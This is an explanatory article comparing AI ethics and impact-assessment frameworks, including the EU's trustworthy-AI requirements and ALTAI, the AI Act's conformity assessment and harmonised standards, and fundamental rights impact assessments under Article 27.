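# Ethics and impact-assessment frameworks for AI systems compared: scope, enforceability and method

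## What kinds of framework are these, and how can they be compared?

A framework for AI ethics or impact assessment is a published set of principles, questions, procedures or legal duties for judging whether an AI system is acceptable. Such systems include software that sifts job applications and tools that give judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academics all write these frameworks, which can seem to have nothing in common. They range from a short statement of values that governments have endorsed to a European Union regulation with fines that run to tens of millions of euros.

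Four families of framework are useful to compare because they rest on different kinds of authority. The EU has seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", which an expert group drew up in 2019, and a law, the AI Act, that turned some of the thinking behind them into duties. Before using an automated system, Canada's federal agencies must complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), a structured assessment of how the system may affect people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, has its AI Principles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework that any organisation may choose to use.

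### Five kinds of instrument

Principles are the loosest kind of framework. The OECD's principles date from 2019 and set out values that AI should respect. They are soft law, meaning that states and firms endorse them but no court or regulator can directly enforce them. A team applying them while building a system still has to work out what to measure.

Self-assessment checklists fill some of that gap with questions, though they can reveal only the problems those questions cover. In 2020 the EU expert group issued the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which an organisation uses to assess its own system against the seven requirements. The organisation doesn't have to show its answers to anyone outside. Finch and Butt (2025), in *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)*, credit ALTAI with helping organisations to map risks early,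 but they also cite a study in which it missed 69% of known AI security vulnerabilities.

An impact assessment links the questions to a decision. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition from the impact assessment profession's international association, which describes a structured process for considering, while a proposed action can still be changed or abandoned, how it would affect people and their environment. In Canada's version, an agency fills in a scored questionnaire about one system, and the score determines which safeguards the agency must adopt.

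Risk-management frameworks deal first with how an organisation runs itself, and then with any single system. The NIST framework, first issued in 2023, divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) that continue for as long as the system exists. It also has "profiles", which describe the current state of a system in a given use and the state the organisation wants (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024, *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*).

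Another kind of framework is binding product law. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats some AI systems roughly as EU law treats machines or toys. Before selling the product, the maker has to show that it meets the rules and put a CE mark on it. The Act bans a few uses and leaves most systems unregulated. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which are those in certain listed categories. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. This assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act, and is often the maker's own internal check. The EU has postponed these duties, so as of December 2026 they are adopted law but do not yet apply.

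The five kinds of framework overlap. The AI Act is product law, but Article 27 requires certain users of high-risk systems, including public authorities, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use. ALTAI is usually described as a checklist, but Stahl and colleagues count it as an impact assessment. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes Canada's impact assessment as "checklist-style". Because a document's label is weak evidence of what it does, a comparison has to look at who must do what.

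### Who assesses, and when

The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, a distinction that is useful well beyond EU law. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a hospital, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A city that builds and uses its own fraud detector is both.

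The distinction between provider and deployer matters because they have different information. The firm has the training data and test results, while the hospital sees who gets hired. An assessment that only one of them completes will predictably miss what the other knows. The roles can also change. Finch and Butt point out that a deployer who repurposes a general-purpose AI model so that it becomes a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

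Timing matters as much as role. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, separates "algorithmic risk assessment", which the creator or buyer of a system does before use, from "algorithmic impact evaluation", which researchers or policymakers do afterwards. Its example of the first is Canada's AIA, and its example of the second is a Stanford study of the risk model in Allegheny County's child welfare office.

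Neither early nor late assessment is clearly better. Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) warn in *Assembling Accountability*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that an early assessment may come before the design choices that matter, and that a late one can provide lessons without helping anyone already harmed. The obvious answer is to do both and to repeat the assessment. Stahl and colleagues found a consensus on repetition among the methods they reviewed. AI systems take in new data and their makers revise them, so a form completed before launch may soon be out of date.

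The remaining distinction is between self-assessment, by the organisation that builds or uses the system, and external audit, by someone else. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, so a law that uses the word may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous independent review. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, therefore sets the names aside and places assessments along two axes, the breadth of the inquiry and the independence of the people conducting it.

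Insiders can read the code, question the designers and change the product. Independent assessors can ask awkward questions and publish the answers, but they often see only a system's inputs and outputs. Such an assessment can still lead to improvements. In the "Gender Shades" audit, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes, Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs through three commercial services that classify faces by gender, and found that the services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. A year later, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for that group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4%.

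Some laws are now meant to create this kind of scrutiny. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the arrangement falls somewhere in the middle of Bogen's second axis.

### Where impact assessment came from

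Impact assessment began in environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed project would affect the human environment before approving it. The Data & Society report describes a 2014 proposal by the oil company Anadarko to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. Anadarko hired consultants, who surveyed the air, soil, water, wildlife and archaeological remains, graded the likely damage, and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse the permit, published the assessment and accepted comments from anyone.

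Privacy law adopted the impact-assessment procedure but left out parts of it. US federal agencies must catalogue how they handle personal information and publish the result, but no single outside body has authority over what they do next. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for risky processing of personal data, but they do not have to publish it.

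*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), from the AI Now Institute, proposes an assessment process for public agencies. An agency would assess its own system, tell the public about the system before acquiring it, invite comments, and let outside researchers examine it in use. People who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it before an oversight body or in court. The agency would repeat the process on a schedule, perhaps every two years.

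The proposal covers any system "no matter how it was acquired". The background to this is a case in New Orleans, where the data company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform free of charge, so the city council was less likely to notice it than an ordinary purchase. The city let the contract lapse after journalists reported on it. Reisman and colleagues argue that a prior assessment would have brought out the objections earlier and might have stopped the system.

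Canada adopted part of the idea within a year. *Assessing the Assessments* (2023), a comparison by the US privacy group EPIC, records that Canada's directive requires agencies to publish their assessments but does not require testing by a third party.

Stahl and colleagues searched four academic databases and three web search engines, wrote to 242 organisations, and had collected 181 documents when they stopped in September 2021. Most of these either discussed impact assessment without explaining how to do one or used AI to assess something else, which left 38 actual methods. Academic institutions had produced 16 of them, public bodies 9, civil society organisations 5, companies and industry bodies 5, and standards or professional bodies 3. The total is best treated as a minimum, because it excludes methods that firms keep private and any that have appeared since.

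### Scope, enforceability and method

Because there are so many methods, several people have proposed ways to compare them. The Data & Society report identifies ten components that all impact assessments share, from the event that triggers one to the redress available to people whom the system harms. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno) uses five dimensions: normative framework, process, methodology, engagement and oversight. Both schemes suit impact assessments better than they suit a set of principles or a statute. Scope, enforceability and method are broader terms that cover all the families of frameworks, but in less detail.

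A framework's scope is the range of systems, organisations, harms and stages of a system's life that it covers. Scope depends mostly on definitions, which can be too broad or too narrow. Reisman and colleagues imagine an agency that has to assess its spell-checker because its definition of "automated decision system" is too broad. Definitions that are too narrow are a more serious problem. One based on the profiling of individuals, such as the GDPR's, can miss policing software that predicts crime by location without profiling anyone, even though it affects the people who live there.

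Harms caused by a system's errors also need to be distinguished from harms it causes when it works as intended. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it fails, but it can also frighten people away from a demonstration when it works as designed. A framework that covers only errors will miss the second kind of harm.

Enforceability depends on whether there is a duty to do the assessment, a supervisor outside the organisation, a penalty, a public record and a remedy for the people affected. These criteria reflect a definition of accountability that the Data & Society report takes from Mark Bovens, in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can question them and pass judgement, and may then face consequences. A company that commissions a human rights assessment of itself and then decides which findings to act on is its own forum. Under this definition, even sincere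 voluntary commitments are not accountability.

The five answers can vary independently. A DPIA is a legal duty, and an organisation that finds a high risk must consult the data protection authority, but the public may never see the document. The public can read US privacy assessments, but no single body can act on them. Among the 38 methods, Stahl and colleagues found little mention of any sanction for skipping the assessment, and most of the documents relied on describing its benefits. The reviewers reasonably worry about "ethics washing", where a company uses the language of ethics to keep regulators away.

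A framework can still have an effect even if the answer to all five questions is "no". The three companies in the Gender Shades audit improved their software although no law obliged them to. Enforceability concerns what somebody can compel, so a framework's actual effects need separate evidence.

Method covers what evidence the assessors gather, who judges it, and against what threshold. The evidence may range from an official's answers on a form to a study like Berk's of a parole board, which Stahl and colleagues hold up as a model. Berk asked whether machine-learning forecasts had changed the share and kinds of inmates the board released, and the number of arrests afterwards. The board had introduced the forecasts gradually, so Berk could compare cases decided with and without them. Few deployers will have data that allow such a comparison. Technical tests alone can also mislead, because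 judges and police officers influence a risk score's inputs and interpret its output, as Reisman and colleagues stress.

Many methods give little guidance on thresholds. Bogen recommends that evaluators decide before running a test what result would worry them, because almost any number can look acceptable afterwards. Skoric and colleagues ask whether an assessment can end in a decision to stop. If it cannot, the organisation is documenting a choice it has already made.

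There are trade-offs between scope, enforceability and method. The New York bias audit uses a definite measure, comparing outcomes by race and gender, but it achieves that precision by taking a narrow view of harm. Principles can cover every system and every harm because they set no thresholds, but without thresholds a regulator would struggle to penalise anyone for falling short. The table gives only a rough position for each family, as a guide to reading.

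| Family | Scope | Enforceability | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU requirements and AI Act | ALTAI: any AI system. AI Act: mainly providers and deployers of high-risk systems | ALTAI: voluntary. AI Act: legal duties, supervisors and fines, with the high-risk rules postponed | ALTAI: the organisation's own answers. AI Act: documentation and conformity assessment, often internal; a FRIA by certain deployers |
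| Algorithmic impact assessment (Canada) | Systems that federal agencies use to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people | Binding on agencies under a government directive; published results | Questionnaire that the agency completes; the score sets an impact level |
| OECD AI Principles | AI in general; addressed to governments and to organisations that build or use it | Soft law: no penalty and no remedy for individuals | Shared values and recommendations; no set test or threshold |
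| Risk management (NIST) | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, at every stage | Voluntary | Continuing internal work under four functions; the organisation sets its own targets |

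## What do the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI ask, and which became law?

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in June 2018, wrote the seven requirements. Its 52 members came from universities, industry and civil society. The group received more than 500 comments on its draft ethics guidelines and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

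The guidelines start from a definition. Trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and "robust" covers a system's social setting as well as its engineering. The ethical part rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. Nobody can build software to principles as abstract as these, so the group derived seven requirements from them. Each one leads to more specific demands, for example:

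1. Human agency and oversight: the people supervising the system have training for the task and can stop it safely.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the developer has tested a fallback plan for when the system fails.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation logs who has access to personal data.
4. Transparency: the organisation can trace which data and which model led to a particular decision.
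5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the team asks the communities affected what "fair" should mean in their case.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the organisation measures the energy that the system uses.
7. Accountability: independent outsiders can audit the system.

Some of the requirements concern properties of the software, such as whether it has a stop button. Others concern how an organisation treats people, which cannot be found by inspecting the software. The guidelines do not separate the two, perhaps because of an assumption that people can trust an AI system itself, which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) calls "non-trivial". Another view is that people can trust only the company or official behind the system. The distinction matters in practice because the AI Act is largely product law, which is better suited to regulating the properties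 of products.

### ALTAI

The guidelines came with a trial set of questions. In the second half of 2019, the expert group collected feedback on these questions through questionnaires, an online forum and fifty interviews with companies. The revised list, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), came out the following July. The group's website for the list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes the revised version as shorter, with fewer overlaps and a clearer distinction between legal obligations and recommendations.

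Many of the questions can be answered yes or no. Some are about what might go wrong, such as "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?" Others are about work the team should have done, such as "Did you red-team/pentest the system?", which means having people attack it to find its weaknesses. Many are about the team's thinking, such as "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" A "yes" to that last question shows that a discussion took place, but not how fair the system is.

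The expert group recommends that a mixed team answer the questions, and suggests including developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. Its examples don't include the people the system makes decisions about, although several questions cover whether the team consulted them.

Users of the web version of ALTAI receive a list of recommendations and a spider diagram with one axis for each requirement. The group disclaims any guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. There is no pass mark, and a team that gives itself the lowest score on all seven can still launch its product.

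Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, welcome ALTAI because it moves the discussion from principles to procedures. But they point out that it ignores risk, so software that allocates airline seats faces the same standard as software that controls the flight. It also ignores an organisation's size. A start-up's low score may be reasonable for a first experiment, but it looks bad on the diagram, and the firm will be reluctant to publish it. The expert group advises organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they begin, yet a system that fails that assessment loses no marks in ALTAI. The web tool also doesn't show how much each answer contributes to the score.

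Radclyffe and colleagues also think ALTAI could protect a company's reputation. If a system with a high score fails, the company can say it did everything anyone could reasonably expect. This advantage seems doubtful while companies score their own systems, because it gives them a reason to score generously.

There is little evidence of how ALTAI works in practice. *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues, 2023) applied it to three European pilot projects in health care for older people, which dealt with neurodegenerative disease, physical rehabilitation at home and cross-border exchange of health data. The teams rated themselves on each requirement from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"), and scored highest on transparency and lowest on technical robustness. The tool produced 43 recommendations on fairness, more than on any other requirement,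 and 17 of them went to at least two projects. It also recommended that all three reduce their environmental impact and enter competitions for AI that addresses this problem.

The scores and recommendations did not match well. Robustness had the lowest scores, but two of the three projects received no recommendations about it. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports a similar mismatch for an industrial system, which scored lower on two requirements but received no advice on either. The tool's design is probably the cause. According to Rajamäki and colleagues, it uses one set of questions to generate recommendations and another to collect self-ratings.

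The participants in the health projects found ALTAI reliable and easy to use. But each belonged to the consortium whose technology they were assessing, and a single coordinator answered for each project instead of the mixed team that the expert group recommends. The study is reasonable evidence that ALTAI gives developers a list of things to do, but it didn't measure whether the systems became safer or fairer as a result.

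### Which requirements became law

The AI Act did not make the seven requirements themselves binding. Recital 27, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Still, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* describes the guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness, and five of the seven requirements clearly resemble provisions of the Act. The table follows the Act as amended in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke marks up the changes article by article in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

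| Requirement | Main articles | What the provider of a high-risk system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | 15 | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and keep track of where the data came from |
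| Transparency | 13 | Supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 (in part), 16 | Examine data for harmful bias and act on it; meet EU accessibility law |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None of the requirements for high-risk systems | Nothing specific |
| Accountability | 9, 11, 12, 17 | Manage risks continuously, document the system, build in logging, run a quality management system |

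Human oversight is the requirement that most closely matches the law. ALTAI and Article 14 both include a stop button and address people relying too much on a machine's output. Under Article 14, when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. An outsider could check compliance with this rule without much argument. Where EU or national lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, they can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from it. ALTAI's questions about addiction and emotional attachment to a system have no counterpart in Article 14.

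Article 15 covers many of the attacks that ALTAI lists, including data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. Neither it nor Article 9 sets numerical thresholds. Article 9 instead requires providers to test a system against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand, which makes Bogen's advice to decide in advance what result would be worrying a legal duty. The provider of a hiring tool therefore initially decides whether the tool is accurate enough if it wrongly rejects one good candidate in twenty.

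On transparency, the expert group wanted the people affected by a decision to understand it well enough to contest it, whereas Article 13 of the Act covers what the provider must tell the deployer. If a hospital buys a CV-sorting tool, Article 13 requires the provider to tell the hospital how accurate the tool is, but not to tell rejected applicants anything. Other parts of the Act fill some of this gap. Article 50 covers telling people that they are talking to a machine, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that deployers make with high-risk systems.

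Privacy itself is mostly absent from Article 10, because the GDPR continues to apply alongside the Act.

For accountability, the Act requires extensive record-keeping. The provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale, keep it for ten years afterwards, and give it to an authority that makes a reasoned request. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and its quality management system must specify which managers and staff are responsible for what. Investigators can use these records. The expert group also wanted redress for people whom a system harms and the possibility of independent audit, but neither is in these four articles. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design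 or by giving the deployer technical information. If the hospital's recruiters never look at a candidate whom the tool ranks low, the provider may well be able to warn about that risk but not control it.

Only part of the fairness requirement became law. Providers must check their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take measures against those biases. They don't have to choose and defend a definition of fairness or consult anyone affected.

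One of the 2026 amendments widens the permission to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias in AI systems. To learn whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently, for example, a company generally needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which is among the data the GDPR protects most strictly. The original Act gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems. Under the amended version, the processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must consider less sensitive or synthetic data first and delete the sensitive data in good time. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

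Of the seven requirements, societal and environmental well-being is the least reflected in the Act. The Act lists environmental protection among its aims and counts serious harm to the environment as a "serious incident". But Article 9 requires providers to manage only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so they can leave a system's electricity consumption out of the risk assessment. Makers of general-purpose AI models, however, must document energy use. Employers must inform staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, while ALTAI's question covers both informing and consulting them.

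The Act encourages the rest but does not require it. Recital 165, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, encourages providers of systems that are not high-risk to draw up codes of conduct and voluntarily apply some or all of the mandatory requirements. It also encourages providers of all systems, including high-risk ones, to apply elements of the 2019 guidelines, such as environmental sustainability.

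The requirements that became law are roughly those one would expect from product law. A regulator can inspect a stop button, a log or a technical file before the product is sold. It would be much harder to certify in advance that a system is good for democracy or won't erode its users' skills, both of which ALTAI covers.

### Conformity assessment

Who carries out the conformity assessment depends on the kind of high-risk system. Annex III lists eight areas, including biometrics, education and employment, which cover most of the systems that the Act treats as high-risk because of their use rather than because they are part of a regulated product. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight areas must follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body.

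Hiring is one of the seven, so the maker of the CV-sorting tool would check its own product. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the steps:

1. The firm verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation and assesses whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the tool, and its arrangements for monitoring the tool after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

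The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the tool. If it later modifies the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment. A tool that keeps learning after sale doesn't need a new assessment as long as it changes only in ways the firm set out in the original documentation.

All three steps depend heavily on paperwork. In the second, someone at the firm has to decide whether the tool is accurate enough and whether its data are representative enough. This method is close to ALTAI's, except that an authority can later demand the file and disagree with it.

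In Recital 125 of the Act, the legislators explained that they thought it right to limit outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had experience of product safety and the risks in areas like hiring and education were of a different kind. The Commission can bring in outside assessors for the other seven areas later, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

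Biometrics is the exception. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's own "common specifications" can choose between internal control and a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments. If there are no such standards or specifications, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Oddly, the arrival of standards will therefore reduce the independent checking that face recognition systems have to undergo. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a market surveillance authority does the notified body's job.

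AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the product's usual assessment procedure, with the AI requirements added. Notified bodies that already assess those products can also assess the AI, once an authority has checked them against some of the AI Act's criteria for such bodies. An expert in the product may not be competent to judge the AI in it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure changes the demands on assessors and identifies blind spots in the rules.

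### Harmonised standards

A firm that checks itself against words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" needs more definite criteria, which EU product law normally provides through harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, and for the AI Act they have given the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. When a standard is ready, the Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who then follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. An authority that thinks the product breaks the rules covered by the standard has to show why.

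Using the standards is voluntary, but Article 17 requires a provider that meets the Act in another way to document how. For a small company, that is likely to be more expensive than buying the standard.

The standards are late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that they could publish a draft without a final vote if national members support it in the consultation. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure". The bodies then deal with any comments in the next version, by which time companies may already be relying on the first. The EU still postponed the high-risk rules, partly, according to Orrick, because of the trouble with standards. The amendments that postponed them also require the Commission to ask for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that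 manufacturers don't have to follow two sets.

The first important result is EN 18286, on quality management systems, which corresponds to Article 17. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), and by September Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's site on standards, listed EN 18286 as published. The site counted 18 published documents from JTC 21, some of them technical reports with no role in conformity assessment, and 35 under development. The unfinished documents included the first part of a "trustworthiness framework" and the standard on risk management, which had gone to national members as a draft in May (CEN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

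A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. In June, CEN still listed EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, says the standard came into force on 14 October 2026, but that isn't evidence of citation, and it is unclear whether the Commission has cited it since June. Providers can buy this finished standard for running their organisation, but the standards for deciding whether a risk is acceptable or a system is robust enough are, on the latest evidence, still drafts.

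### Can a standards committee judge rights?

Much of the Act's meaning depends on the standards, so it matters who writes them. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies that have traditionally set standards for things like plugs and pressure vessels. The European Ombudsman has published an account of a complaint about the AI standards process. The complainant met the Commission in January 2025 and raised, in particular, the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21.

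A better mix of experts might not be enough. Engineers can measure how much more often a hiring tool rejects women than men, but legislatures and courts should decide how large a difference is tolerable and what could justify it. If a committee writes a number into a standard, it is in effect making discrimination law without a mandate. If it prescribes only a procedure, a company can follow the procedure, find a large disparity, record it properly and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. JTC 21's work already goes well beyond conventional engineering, and its 2026 publications include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

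The argument for standards is that general principles can't be tested without them. EVS, Estonia's standards body, argues in its announcement of EN 18286 that harmonised standards create legal certainty and "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". Without an agreed way to measure accuracy, each provider will measure it in the way that suits its product, and an authority will struggle to prove a breach. There are also safeguards, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, an authority can rebut the presumption of conformity, and discrimination law applies to the hospital whatever mark is on the software.

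This reply is convincing for logging, cybersecurity and robustness, where the disagreements are mostly technical and a common test is better than none. It is weaker for bias. The drafters of a standard could reasonably specify how to measure and report a disparity, which would improve on ALTAI's "did you consider", but they have no authority to decide how much disparity is acceptable. The Act does not separate those two tasks, so for now the separation depends on the drafters' restraint and on how closely the Commission reviews what they submit.

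## How does a fundamental rights impact assessment work?

Providers carry most of the duties described so far, but they can't foresee every way their customers will use a product. Article 27 of the AI Act therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It covers the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to a court. The European Parliament added this duty during the negotiations. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, explains that the Commission's proposal had emphasised fundamental rights without working them adequately into its rules on risk.

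### What Article 27 requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use any high-risk system on the Annex III list, except systems for critical infrastructure. Recital 96 of the Act gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Any other deployer must do a FRIA if it uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

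A public hospital that buys the CV-sorting tool must therefore do a FRIA, and a private hospital probably must too. A supermarket chain with the same tool does not have to, although its applicants face much the same risks. Parliament's version would have covered deployers of all high-risk systems outside critical infrastructure, but the Commission and the member states pressed for a narrower duty, according to Mantelero.

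The assessment has six elements:

1. the process in which the deployer will use the system
2. how long and how often the deployer will use it
3. the kinds of people and groups it is likely to affect
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
5. how human oversight will work, following the provider's instructions
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its handling of complaints.

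The deployer may not have the information it needs for the element on risks. Mantelero finds the Act vague on whether the provider must give the deployer its own assessment of the effects on rights as well as the instructions, and would have preferred a clear duty to disclose.

The wording of the last element, "if the risks materialise", is awkward because it most naturally refers to a plan for after something has gone wrong. Mantelero argues that a risk materialises as soon as a deployer designs a particular use of the system, so the measures must include prevention. Otherwise, a law meant to prevent harm would require only remedies. This reading is sensible as policy but harder to support from the text, because Parliament's draft expressly required a detailed plan for mitigating harm and the final version dropped that requirement. Article 27 also sets no level of risk at which the deployer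 must give up the system.

The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. The deployer must update the information when it considers that any of the six elements has changed, so it decides when the document is out of date.

Once the assessment is complete, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and send in a completed template. It doesn't have to wait for approval. Where an authority has let a system onto the market for exceptional reasons, such as public security, the deployer may be exempt from notifying. Mantelero thinks notification may make deployers take FRIAs more seriously than DPIAs, which data protection authorities usually see only if they ask or there is a lawsuit. However, the Act leaves the penalties for skipping a FRIA to the member states.

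Article 27 itself doesn't require the deployer to publish the assessment or consult anyone. Recital 96 mentions only that deployers "could involve" representatives of the people affected, independent experts and civil society organisations. Under Parliament's draft, most deployers would have had to notify such groups and allow six weeks for replies.

### What a DPIA would miss

Suppose a city brings in a system that recommends which applications for housing benefit to refuse. The system clears the backlog so quickly that the city sends out a year's worth of refusals in two months. The appeals office still has four staff, so the wait for a hearing grows from six weeks to ten months. A tenant whom the city wrongly refused may lose the flat before winning the appeal, even though the city's data are accurate, secure and lawfully held.

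A DPIA would probably miss this harm, because it starts from the processing of personal data and the cause here is the size of the appeals office. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a position paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, argues more generally that some harms to rights come from automation itself, from a system's design or from non-personal data.

In principle, a DPIA could catch some of these harms, because the GDPR refers to people's rights and freedoms in general. Mantelero acknowledges that both assessments take place before use, concentrate on rights, need experts and have to be repeated. But in practice DPIAs give minimal attention to rights other than data protection. When they do consider another right, they justify the conclusion in data protection terms, which hides the reasoning about the right itself. *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments*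 makes a similar criticism of the guidance on DPIAs, and the EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), found in interviews that existing assessments did not systematically cover risks to rights.

### Cross-references and the template

Under the original Article 27, the FRIA would "complement" a DPIA that already met one of the obligations. The 2026 amendment lets the deployer instead cite the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy them in.

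The argument for this change is that a city with a DPIA for its benefits system has already described the system, the applicants and probably the human oversight. Repeating this takes time that the same few officials could spend on the appeals backlog, and the two documents may contradict each other. FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, calls simplification "welcome", but not if it comes at the expense of fundamental rights (FRA).

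EDRi accepts that cross-references can be harmless where the DPIA covers the same issue. But it worries that deployers will claim the DPIA covers everything, cite it and never do the FRIA. The amended text doesn't permit that, because it allows cross-references only for obligations that the DPIA has already met. The city, for example, couldn't honestly cite its DPIA on the appeals backlog if the DPIA doesn't mention appeals.

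Somebody at the authority would have to notice, though, and a bare cross-reference may lead to a document the authority doesn't hold. Combined forms carry a milder version of the same risk. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, begins with a description of the project "in relation to data processing", which makes a team more likely to think about databases than about the appeals office.

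Much therefore depends on the official template, which is still a draft. The Commission's AI Office published it on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the order of the six elements and comes with a notice explaining who must do an assessment and when. The AI Office has invited deployers to try it on their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans an automated online version. The duty to do a FRIA applies from 2 December 2027.

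Mantelero warned in 2024 against relying on a questionnaire. It can help a deployer collect facts, but an automated one has to be much the same for everybody, while the effect on rights depends on the setting. It is worth checking whether the final version lets a deployer answer the question about risks just by citing its DPIA.

### How to rate a risk to a right

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but gives them no way to tell a serious one from a slight one. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has proposed a method. The team first asks whether it needs AI at all, and asks again at the end, when it knows more about the risks. In between, it makes four judgements about each right that the system might affect:

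- **Probability:** how probable the adverse outcome is
- **Exposure:** how much of the group at risk it could reach
- **Gravity:** how serious the harm would be, especially for vulnerable people
- **Effort:** how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse it.

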